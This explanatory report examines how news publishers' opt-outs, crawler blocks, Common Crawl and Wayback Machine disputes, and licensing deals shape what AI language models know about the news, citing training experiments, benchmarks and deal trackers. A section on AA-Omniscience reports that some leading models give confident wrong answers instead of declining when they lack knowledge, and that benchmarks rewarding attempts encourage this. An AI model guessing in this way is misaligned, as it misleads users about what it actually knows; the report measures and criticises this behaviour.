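The models in the first four rows trained for about 16% more steps than the basic model they were compared with, so some of their gains may come from the extra training. That can't explain why newspapers helped twice as much as nonfiction books, since the model trained on nonfiction books had the same number of extra steps and the books contained more words. The extra training also doesn't affect the last row, where both models trained for the same number of steps.

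Only some of the 28 tasks test factual knowledge. Others test translation, summarizing, grammar and recognizing the tone of reviews, and a model could improve on those by reading well-edited Norwegian without learning any news. Questions about world knowledge formed their own group, and on those the extended model ranked above the basic one when both were trained from scratch.

The advantage nearly vanished when the teams started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model already trained on other, mostly English text. The version without publishers' text even ranked slightly ahead on world knowledge. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. Mistral 7B may have been trained on so much text already that adding more helped little, or its undisclosed training data may have contained similar material. If the second explanation is right, the comparison did not isolate the effect of publishers'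 text.

After the results came out, some rights holders objected to how the project had interpreted its agreements, and the teams removed about 1 billion words of newspapers from the basic corpus so that they could release a model. The new models performed "on par" with the old ones, but the cut was about 2.5% of the words, much less than the difference between the basic and extended corpora.

The Norwegian and Swiss results are consistent if repetition protects facts. Fan and colleagues removed web pages from an enormous English corpus in which other sites had often repeated the same material. The Norwegian teams added books and newspapers from a national library that has digitised about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Much of this text probably had few copies online, and fewer people write web pages in Norwegian than in English. This makes *k* in the formula above smaller,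 so each source matters more. But the Norwegian experiment also measured language skills and doubled the amount of text, so on its own it can't confirm this explanation.

### Larger models that respect opt-outs

*Apertus* describes two Swiss models of the same name, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both are much larger than the models Fan and colleagues tested. The developers estimate that applying the opt-outs of January 2025 to older pages removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The filter was incomplete because they checked robots.txt files only for the million largest English sites and the million largest non-English ones, and kept pages when they couldn't find the file.

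On seven tests of factual knowledge, the smaller Apertus model averaged 56.9%, compared with 53.2% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 58.6% for Qwen2.5. The larger Apertus model averaged 58.9%, well below the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (66.7%) and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size (72.5%).

Larger models may lose more when publishers opt out, which would explain this pattern. But the developers suspect they trained the larger model with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step. If so, the model would have learned too little from the text it did have.

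*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that came out in October 2026. The team continued training both models on text, images and sound, again without opted-out pages. The averages below cover six tests that the team groups as factual knowledge, so they are not comparable with the earlier seven-test averages.

| Model | Parameters | Factual knowledge average |
|---|---|---|
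| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion | 43.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 60.1% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 47.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 67.7% |

At the smaller size, Apertus performs about as well as Llama and OLMo, an American model whose developers also publish their training data. A developer can therefore exclude opted-out pages and still build a small model as knowledgeable as several well-known rivals. The larger Apertus does worse than a version of OLMo less than half its size. Qwen is far ahead at both sizes, but opted-out news pages probably explain little of that lead, since the models also differ in age, design, amount of training and much of their data.

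The averages also mix factual knowledge with other skills. One of the six tests, SQuAD, supplies a passage and asks questions about it. The smaller Apertus model's SQuAD score fell from 32.1% in the first version to 17.6% in the second, while its average on the other five tests rose from 46.1% to 48.7%. These changes nearly cancel out, so a reader who looked only at the overall average would see almost no change in factual knowledge.

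Apertus does well on facts in many languages. On Global-MMLU, a school and university exam translated into dozens of languages, the smaller Apertus model scored 56.0%, compared with 52.7% for Llama and 44.3% for OLMo. Its developers devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English. Their choice of training text may have affected the model's knowledge more than publishers' decisions to withhold pages.

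None of these comparisons measures the compliance gap, because the developers did not train a second Apertus with the blocked pages included. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took up to 4,096 processors, so a matched pair would be expensive even for a national project. Nobody appears to have repeated Fan and colleagues' paired experiment at that size. For now, the best evidence on large models comes from comparing rival models, which differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the blocked pages.

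### A test without the blocked facts

Factual tests could also miss a loss of knowledge if they leave out the facts that publishers have withheld. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with definite answers, many of them about obscure facts, such as the birth date of an Algerian artist. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut it to 1,000 questions to make a cleaner test of what a model knows without searching.

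After removing duplicates, they had 2,664 questions. They then dropped 809 (30.4%) whose reference pages came from publishers that had used Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls to refuse AI uses, which left 1,855. They explained that obscure information "might only be found on very few websites", so a developer that respected the publishers' wishes might have no other source.

This is fair to developers who obey opt-outs, because their models don't lose points for missing facts the developers had no permission to collect. But it makes the test nearly useless for measuring how much knowledge models lose because of opt-outs. If a model lost every fact behind those 809 questions, its score on the remaining ones would stay the same. Haas and colleagues also found that established encyclopedias were prominent among the sources of the final 1,000 questions. When a newspaper blocks its pages,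 the facts in them are most likely to remain available in encyclopedias.

In their own figures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% before the cut and 55.0% after it. The score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. These results imply that Gemini scored roughly 53% on the removed questions, only about two points lower than on the others.

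If most opted-out facts had been missing from Gemini's training data, the drop should have been much bigger. Google may have collected the pages before the publishers opted out, or found the same facts elsewhere. Some publishers may have blocked only OpenAI or Anthropic. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't show whether models will know facts first published after a block.

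### When a missing fact becomes a wrong answer

The Swiss results on blocked pages come from multiple-choice tests, which usually don't let a model decline to answer. They therefore can't show whether a model trained without those pages makes more false statements in ordinary use, which depends on how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes guess rates under the name "hallucination rate" for a test covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its guess rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

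The rates differ widely between leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate. Even the most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 68% of the questions correctly, so every model had many chances to guess.

The extra errors caused by opt-outs can be estimated with a simple product:

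extra wrong answers = facts lost × guess rate

If blocking removed 100 facts that users ask about, a model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59 more wrong answers, about 15 times as many as the 4 from a model that guesses as often as Gemini 4 Argon. This assumes that models guess about lost news as often as they guess about the subjects in the test. They may guess more if an older article in their training data gives a plausible but outdated answer, or less if training has made them more likely to decline questions about recent events.

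Models guess partly because of how they are tested. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it pointed out that most benchmarks reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. All but three of the models it had tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

Developers have since shown that they can change a model's guess rate without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guess rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% isn't strictly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

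Such improvements could easily outweigh the effect of opt-outs on accuracy. If a model can't answer 400 of 1,000 questions, cutting its guess rate from 92% to 51% would prevent 164 wrong answers. If the gap that Fan and colleagues found on the *New York Times* questions were real, it would mean 14 lost facts per 1,000 questions, which would produce about eight wrong answers at a guess rate of 59%.

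## What happens to older news when archives close

When a newspaper blocks crawlers, the articles they have already copied usually stay in existing collections, so a model may be more accurate about the newspaper's older reporting than about its recent reporting. This is an inference from how crawling works, and no published study appears to have tested it directly by comparing a model's accuracy on articles the same outlets published before and after they blocked crawlers.

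### How the date of an article changes its chances

Suppose the newspaper in the swimming pool example has been in print since 1920, has put its articles on the open web since 2005, and blocked AI crawlers in October 2023. What a model can learn from it depends on when the articles appeared and how the developer treats crawls made before the block.

| When the paper reported it | Developer keeps its old crawls | Developer removes opted-out sites from old crawls | Developer has a licence for the whole archive |
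|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–2004, in print | Only what others have put online | Only what others have put online | All of it, if somebody has scanned the paper |
| 2005 to October 2023, on the open web | Whatever crawlers copied | Only copies on other sites | All of it |
| Since October 2023 | Only copies on other sites | Only copies on other sites | All of it |

When a newspaper opts out, only developers who keep their old crawls end up with a model that covers the newspaper's recent past much better than its present. The Apertus team also applied opt-outs to pages copied years earlier, so it gave up the older articles as well as the new ones.

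The change at the block is also more gradual than it looks in the table. Crawlers don't visit every page on the day it appears, so they may have missed some articles from the months before the block. Articles from those months also had less time than older ones to spread to other sites before many of those sites blocked crawlers too.

### Which periods models know best

The closest evidence comes from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of where models' knowledge of the news ends. The team asked 35 models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched the correct one. The team then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's average score fell abruptly.

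Many models had two such dates. They answered well about the earliest events, less well about events in the next year or so, and hardly at all about later ones.

| Model | Earliest events | Later events | After the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 1.25, until February 2023 | 0.93, until December 2024 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 1.11, until February 2023 | 0.88, until May 2024 | 0.13 |
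| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 0.72, until September 2023 | No separate period | 0.19 |

The dates fit poorly with blocking as the cause of the weaker middle period, although losing recent news to blocking could produce that pattern. The first drop came in February 2023 for 12 of the 35 models, six months before OpenAI explained how to block GPTBot. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models mainly on text that ended in early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. RefinedWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, also ends in February 2023, though that may be a coincidence.

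Blocks on GPTBot are unlikely to explain why scores fell for both versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The timing seems to fit for the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, whose score fell in September 2023, a month after the instructions for blocking GPTBot appeared and ten months before OpenAI's stated end date for the training data. But the smaller version's score weakened at the end of July 2023, before those instructions appeared.

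The results for Grok-4, made by Elon Musk's xAI, are evidence against a large effect. Its average score was 1.67 for events from January 2021 to November 2024, with no drop during that period, although about half of the leading news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023 and many had blocked other crawlers. The test can't show where xAI got its facts, but it shows that a model could still learn the main news of 2024.

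These questions were about facts that blocking threatens least. On average, ten outlets had reported each story, and all the questions came from 11 large British and American news sites. Stories that only one paper covered would be a much harder test. Researchers could adapt the method by using them and comparing each outlet's articles from before and after its block. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions for individual countries, starting with Poland, and these should at least include less famous events.

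The models also differed in how often they declined to answer when they no longer had information about the news. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and got most of the rest wrong. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

### Why training text leans towards the past

Training text can be older than its label suggests even when nobody opts out. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a way to find a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge actually reflects, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model predicts the 2019 version of a page better than the 2023 version, it probably learned mostly from text like the 2019 version.

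The team collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They used these to test RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The model best matched the versions from mid-2019. The researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data predated 2023. New web crawls had picked up old copies, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many of them because they differed slightly.

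Another model in the study, FalconRW, is closer to the case of a publisher that opts out. Its developers had excluded wikipedia.org from the training data, but the model still learned from Wikipedia text on other websites. It best matched Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, although its training data included pages crawled as late as February 2023. A model trained without a newspaper's own site would likewise learn its reporting from copies, which stay as they were when they were made. If the newspaper later corrects the swimming pool vote from 7–4 to 6–5, the copies may still give the old count. The effect on news is probably smaller, because most news articles change much less than popular Wikipedia pages do.

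Cheng and colleagues also tested three families of models on *New York Times* articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The models were less familiar with articles from early 2020 onwards, when the web crawls they were trained on ended. The researchers had no articles from after July 2020 to test. They noted that Common Crawl had stopped collecting the *Times* and removed its articles from recent releases, so the newspaper's refusal made it harder to measure what models knew about its later reporting.

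A model trained on many years of text can answer with a fact from the wrong year. *Set the Clock* (2024) describes an experiment with questions whose answers changed over time, such as who holds a record or an office. It covers the years 2020 to 2023 and reports that models' answers came from different years in no orderly way. Its methods could shift a model's answers towards a chosen year. This helps when a model has learned both the old and new facts, but it can't supply a fact from an article the model never had.

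### Newspapers from before the web

Robots.txt matters little for most print-era journalism, because a crawler can't copy a newspaper that exists only on paper or microfilm. Libraries have scanned many old newspapers, but copyright limits which scans developers can use freely.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large public collection of training text that includes out-of-copyright books and newspapers. It draws on digitised papers from Europeana Newspapers and on material from the French National Library. Its compilers credit the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive with clarifying the copyright status of such works, so the law that lets publishers opt out has also helped developers use older material. For German texts, which include historical newspapers and magazines, the compilers kept only titles published before 1884 to be sure they were out of copyright.

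A developer who relied on that German collection could train a model on reports from 1880 but not from 1930. Articles on the open web begin only in the 1990s, which leaves a gap of about a century. The gap is shorter in some countries because their rules and collections differ. Publishers and national libraries can fill it by supplying scans, as Norway's National Library did for its experiment, and some publishers sell access to their archives.

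Nobody seems to have measured this gap by asking models about newspaper reports from each decade. *Can LLMs Act as Historians* (2026) tested 18 models on the history of China's imperial examinations, which spans about 1,300 years, and found significant weaknesses. But its 400 questions, written by historians, test research skills such as handling conflicting evidence as well as factual recall, so a model could do badly even if it had read every surviving newspaper.

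### The dispute over Common Crawl's old copies

Models are most likely to know the articles in publishers' archives that were on the open web before the publishers began blocking crawlers. Whether new models can still learn from those articles depends partly on whether Common Crawl keeps its copies.

The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, after counting at least 16 million records of its content there. That November, *Times* spokesperson Charlie Stadtlander said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that it had removed "approximately 50%" of the members' content. Other publishers received estimates that rose from 50% to 70% and then 80%.

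In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that many of these articles were still in the archive, findings summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The dates on the archive's content files showed no sign that anyone had modified them since 2016. Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. The tool gave similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from it that its articles were gone. *The Atlantic* has a stake in the dispute, since its own articles were among those Reisner found, but anyone with enough storage can download the files and check.

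Common Crawl's Rich Skrenta denied the accusation of lying. He said that the search tool reflects how Common Crawl builds its indexes, which may differ from what the archive stores, and that nobody had ever claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete". He also repeated that the files can't be edited without breaking them. Skrenta thus answered the charge of bad faith but conceded the main finding, that the articles are still there. He did not explain the percentages. If nobody can delete anything, Common Crawl can't have deleted half of the Danish articles. The figures may have referred to hidden addresses, but Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where they came from.

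The two sides also disagree about paywalls. Skrenta says Common Crawl never goes behind them. Reisner found that many news sites send the whole article before code in the reader's browser checks for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it saves the full text. Both descriptions can be accurate, and models may therefore have learned from older articles that most readers had to pay for.

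In its June 2026 legal demand, Digital Content Next told Common Crawl to stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" its members' protected content and to remove the copies it already had, according to Tobitt. The group's lawyers are also considering whether Common Crawl's assurances amounted to negligent or fraudulent misrepresentation. They say that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then blamed its failure to do so on the cost of solving technical problems. Common Crawl could presumably write new files without the articles and withdraw the old ones, but for an archive of many petabytes that would be a large job for a small team. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

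Even full deletion would have little effect on existing training datasets. Developers have made more than 50 from Common Crawl, and people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Deletion would mainly affect anyone building a new dataset from the old crawls, who would lose the publishers' articles from before the blocks as well as after.

### Local papers and the Internet Archive

Publishers have also begun to shut out the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 refused at least one crawler associated with the Archive. By May the total was 382, including 342 local outlets (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). The full sample was 93% American. No later count appears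 to have been published.

A few companies own many of these sites. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owned about 80% of the sites in the January count. By May, the list included many papers owned by five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. A policy change at one of these companies can close the archives of papers in hundreds of towns at once.

The increase between the two counts probably overstates how many sites changed their policy, because in May Deck and Tameez looked for more crawler names and checked some sites outside the original list. Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine also told them that it doesn't use "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", one of the names they counted, or "ia_archiverbot". WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) separately reports that 23 major news sites block "ia_archiverbot". A site that blocks only these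 two names may still be open to the Archive, even if its owner meant to keep the Archive out.

The strictest blocks also may not appear in robots.txt. The *New York Times* uses technical measures that go beyond it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). *The Guardian* is less strict. It still lets the Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface and the Archive's API, which other programs use to request data, according to WIRED.

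Publishers who fear AI scraping through the Archive also have old articles to sell. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) describes back catalogues as a "hot commodity" for training. In July 2025, Alden Global Capital, the hedge fund that owns two of the five local publishers, ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers demanding that AI companies get permission and pay fairly. As of May 2026, no publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine.

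The Internet Archive says it limits how fast anyone can request pages and watches for new scraping patterns. Its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. Graham called the publishers' reasoning "unfounded" in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. He argues that the danger comes from how people download saved pages, which the Archive can control, and that saving the pages does no harm in itself. His argument is a good one for limits like *The Guardian*'s over a complete block if the Archive's controls work, but it gives publishers no way to check that they do.

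If the controls do work, the Wayback Machine supplies little text for training, so blocking it takes little away from today's models. The loss comes later, when the original pages disappear. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, estimates that the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15% of the pages that would otherwise have vanished. Neither figure is specific to news, but if Alam's estimate holds for the 2013 pages, about six in every 100 pages from that year survive only because of the Archive.

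Blocks are only one cause of gaps in this record. In *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, Deck and Tameez (2025) found that the number of homepage snapshots from 100 news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025, which they attributed to a "breakdown" in archiving projects.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, expects the remaining record to be less reliable. In *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, he warns that future historians studying 2025 will find saved copies of conspiracy sites but not of the *New York Times*. The *Times* keeps its own archive, so it is a poor example of a newspaper at risk of being forgotten. However, Graham recalls one of the paper's researchers saying that the Wayback Machine had material they couldn't find in that archive.

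A small paper's articles are at greater risk because its website may go offline when the owner closes the paper. B.J. Mendelson, who edits the *Monroe Gazette* newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, relies on saved articles from outlets that have closed or barely function. If the paper that reported the swimming pool vote closed without leaving a saved copy, neither a later reporter nor an AI assistant could look up the vote. *The Guardian*'s approach avoids this loss because the Archive still has a copy that it could make public later.

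## Who has signed licensing deals, and what the deals cover

A licence can fill many of the gaps that blocking leaves, but only for the AI company that pays and only for the uses in the contract. Most publishers known to have signed are large and based in the United States or Western Europe. Their early deals often covered training, while newer ones focus more on supplying news for AI answers.

### What a contract can include

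The Associated Press licensed OpenAI to train on its archive going back to 1985, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication that tracks publishers' AI deals. Other contracts cover both old and new articles. *Time* gave OpenAI its 101-year archive and its current reporting. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) gives the French AI company Mistral a live feed of all its text stories in six languages.

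Display rights determine what publisher content users see. OpenAI announced in December 2023 that Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and Politico, would let ChatGPT summarise articles that readers would otherwise have to pay for. A publisher can also exclude some of its content from a deal. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that Amazon gets articles from the *New York Times*, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, but not from its product review site, Wirecutter.

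News publishers often receive a fixed sum, as Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) note in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Some deals add a variable payment. Under one of these, OpenAI pays People Inc. at least $16 million a year, according to Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the *Mirror*, the *Express* and many British regional papers, based on how much it uses their articles. Perplexity offers some publishers a share of its advertising revenue.

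Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that OpenAI pays News Corp in substantial credits for its tools as well as cash. They argue that such credits tie a publisher to one supplier, because switching becomes expensive once the publisher has built its systems on that supplier's models. They also found that the people who created the material received a share of the money in only seven of 24 major data deals. *Le Monde* is an exception among newspapers, since its journalists won a 25% share through their union.

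The form of payment could affect which articles an assistant uses. An AI company that pays a fixed fee can use a licensed article repeatedly at no extra cost. If it pays for each use, it has a reason to have its assistant draw on free pages instead.

### From training to display

The deals below show how the emphasis has changed. The terms come from company announcements where possible, and the deal values come mostly from press reports.

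| Date | Deal | Training | Use in answers | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | Yes | Not announced | Undisclosed |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Yes | Summaries with links | Tens of millions of euros a year |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | Unclear | Display of current and archived articles | Over $250 million for five years |
| April 2025 | *Washington Post* and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Summaries, quotes and links | Undisclosed |
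| May 2025 | *New York Times* and Amazon | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts | $20–25 million a year |
| May 2026 | Folha, UOL and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Summaries with links | Undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Associated Press and Anthropic | Not mentioned | Election-night results | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's announcement of its News Corp deal, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), doesn't make clear whether the deal covers training. It describes permission to display articles and "to enhance its products", which could include training. Press Gazette describes the deal as covering the use of News Corp's articles in OpenAI's language models.

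The shift from licensing news for training to licensing it for use in AI answers is clearest in two publishers that signed more than once. The Associated Press licensed an archive to OpenAI for training in 2023, then agreed in January 2025 to send Google a live feed for its Gemini app. In 2024, *Le Monde* let OpenAI train on its articles and show them to users, but its 2025 contract with Perplexity covers the use of its articles in answers and excludes training. The *Le Monde* comparison is imperfect because Perplexity is mainly a search company and may have had less interest in training rights.

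Digiday's *What The Washington Post’s deal with OpenAI says about the future* gives several reasons for the change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search in October 2024 and needed fresh news for it. Developers had already trained on much of the web without paying. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer, said that buying training rights now could look like "an implicit admission" that they should have paid all along, which could hurt them in court. Bill Gross, whose start-up ProRata sells a rival system based on licensed articles, said AI companies don't need the extra words "that badly for training".

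Some deals still cover training. The *New York Times* said its agreement with Amazon included "training Amazon’s proprietary foundation models", in a release quoted in PYMNTS's *NY Times Inks AI Licensing Agreement With Amazon*. Rob Kelly, who tracks public deals in music, images and video as well as news, found that two of the 12 deals signed in 2023 gave live access or attribution, compared with 11 of 28 in 2024. In June 2026, he projected 34 of 36 for the full year in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). By September, he put the share of deals that emphasise training at roughly 40–50%, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). These shares can total more than 100% because one contract can cover both uses.

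Kelly also says that the vast majority of deals in 2024 included training. His newer figure isn't directly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. The number of AI companies buying training rights may therefore have fallen less than it appears from the two figures.

### Two deals that followed a dispute

Folha, the publisher of one of Brazil's main newspapers, sued OpenAI in August 2025, demanding that it stop using Folha's articles without payment and destroy the models that used them. The lawsuit ended with a May 2026 deal under which Folha and the web portal UOL supply ChatGPT with real-time news, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised both companies links, attribution and access to its tools. It didn't mention training or the lawsuit, so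 the public can't tell whether OpenAI may keep using models trained on Folha's older articles.

According to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on an article in the American trade magazine *Adweek*, Anthropic long refused to buy news, arguing that fair use allowed it to collect articles with a crawler. Some publishers blocked the crawler to force Anthropic to negotiate, and without their latest articles Claude answered questions about current events poorly. Two unnamed sources told *Adweek* that Anthropic had licensed the Associated Press's results for the night of the US midterm elections. The deal gives some support to publishers who think blocking crawlers leads to payment. But Anthropic bought a stream of vote counts, which are hard to get quickly from anyone else and are far less than a newspaper's whole output.

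### How many deals there are

Published totals range from 73 to about 280, mostly because the people counting include different things.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurcys and Fenwick | April 2026 | Deals between rights holders of all kinds and AI companies | About 280 |
| Interspace Music | Early 2026 | AI licences across the creative industries | 274 |
| Media and the Machine | June 2026 | Public content deals | 91, of which 48 are for news |
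| The Media Copilot | September 2026 | The same tracker, three months later | 99 |
| Jia and colleagues | Published 2026 | Public data deals | 73, of which 26 are for news |
| *Platforms and Publishers* | February 2025 | Deals between technology companies and publishers | 100 |

The two largest totals include many deals outside journalism. Jurcys and Fenwick take their total from CREATe, a copyright research centre, while Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries* describes a count commissioned by the British record industry. For news, Kelly's count of 48 is the most recent.

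The tracker *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) had a higher total more than a year earlier, probably because it splits up announcements that others count once. In December 2024, for example, Perplexity announced deals with more than a dozen publishers in one day. The tracker also lists 704 news brands that the deals are thought to cover, a number that is so high because one contract with a chain can include hundreds of titles. Counting brands gives a better idea of which facts an AI company can buy, but contracts are the right unit for studying how often the two industries reach an agreement.

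People also disagree about what counts as a deal. Kelly's tracker includes a $100 million arrangement between the *New York Times* and Google, although the *Times* called its later contract with Amazon its first AI licence. In December 2025, Google began paying a group of publishers to test AI features in Google News. Press Gazette lists these agreements but notes that they are not licences.

### Where the publishers are

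The next table groups publishers by where they are based. It draws on Press Gazette's list, adds the Brazilian deal, and leaves out ProRata's many small partners. Trackers don't record circulation or staff numbers, so the kind of publisher serves as a proxy for size.

| Country | Main language | Publishers with deals | Kind of publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | Associated Press, *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, News Corp, Gannett, Hearst, CNN, Fox News and others | News agency, national papers, broadcasters, magazine groups, large local chains |
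| United Kingdom | English | *Financial Times*, *Guardian*, *Independent*, Reuters, Reach, Future | News agency, national papers, magazine group, large regional chain |
| Germany | German | Axel Springer, *Der Spiegel*, *Stern*, NTV | National papers, magazines and a broadcaster |
| France | French | *Le Monde*, AFP | National paper, news agency |
| Spain | Spanish | Prisa Media | National newspaper group |
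| Norway and Sweden | Norwegian, Swedish | Schibsted | National newspaper group |
| Japan | Japanese | NewsPicks, Minkabu Infonoid | Online business and financial news |
| Brazil | Portuguese | Folha, UOL, Estadão (Google only) | National papers, web portal |
| Mexico | English | *Mexico News Daily* | News site |
| Argentina | Spanish | Infobae (Google only) | Large news site |
| South Korea | Korean | Yonhap (Google only) | News agency |
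| Indonesia | Indonesian | Antara, Kompas (Google only) | News agency, national paper |
| India | English | *Times of India* (Google only) | National paper |

OpenAI's partners are even more concentrated. Of the 19 news groups that have signed with OpenAI in these sources, ten are American and three are British. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google employee who now advises publishers, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. This pattern roughly fits Germany, France, Spain and Brazil, but not the United States or Britain. With one deal per country, OpenAI may have a contract to use *Le Monde*'s coverage in ChatGPT but no contract with any regional French paper.

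Press Gazette's list includes no African publisher and only one in South Asia, the *Times of India*. Other Indian publishers complained to a Delhi court in January 2025 that OpenAI had signed deals abroad but none in India. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to fund training and technical advice for 128 newsrooms in Europe, Asia Pacific, Latin America and South Asia, but the agreement did not include buying their journalism.

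The list may miss some deals in these regions. It is an English-language tracker, and in late May 2026 it still showed Folha as suing OpenAI days after the two had settled, so it could easily overlook a smaller contract in Nairobi or Dhaka. Some outlets may also have sold their articles indirectly. Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, has described AI licences covering nearly 4,000 sources in more than 160 countries, a far wider range than the table shows. But few AI users have access to Factiva, so those licences may do little to improve ChatGPT's answers about Kenya.

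National wealth doesn't fully explain which publishers lack deals. Denmark is rich, but no Danish news outlet had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute examined the market in 2026. Almost the whole Danish industry bargains through one organisation, DPCMO, which announced a lawsuit against OpenAI that February. If DPCMO wins or settles, all its members, including small ones, could be paid at once.

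### Local papers

Whether a licensing deal covers a local paper often depends more on the paper's owner than on its size. If the newspaper in the swimming pool example belongs to Gannett, Perplexity can use its report on the council vote under Gannett's contract. Hearst's deal with OpenAI similarly covers 40 newspapers. An independent paper would have to negotiate its own deal.

*Lawsuit or License?* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, notes that the vast majority of news publishers lack the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are worst off, since big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to find them. Payments also vary widely. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to another $50 million a year from Meta, while OpenAI was reportedly offering other news organisations between $1 million and $5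 million a year in 2024. Ulrike Langer, who analyses AI in journalism, describes two tiers in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, with "serious money" at the top for news agencies and the largest publishers.

Apple's deals may be a partial exception. In November 2026 it arranged to use journalism from more than 20 news organisations in Siri, and Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that some of them are local. That is still a small number compared with the thousands of local papers in the United States.

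Collective licences could reach many more outlets. The RSL Collective wants to sell AI companies one licence for all its members' content. It told the Reuters Institute it had about 1,500 members, though its licensing plan was not yet active. ProRata has signed agreements covering almost 1,500 publications and promises them half the revenue from its AI answers. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata hadn't paid any of them yet. Neither scheme yet supplies news to the most widely used assistants.

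### What outsiders can't see

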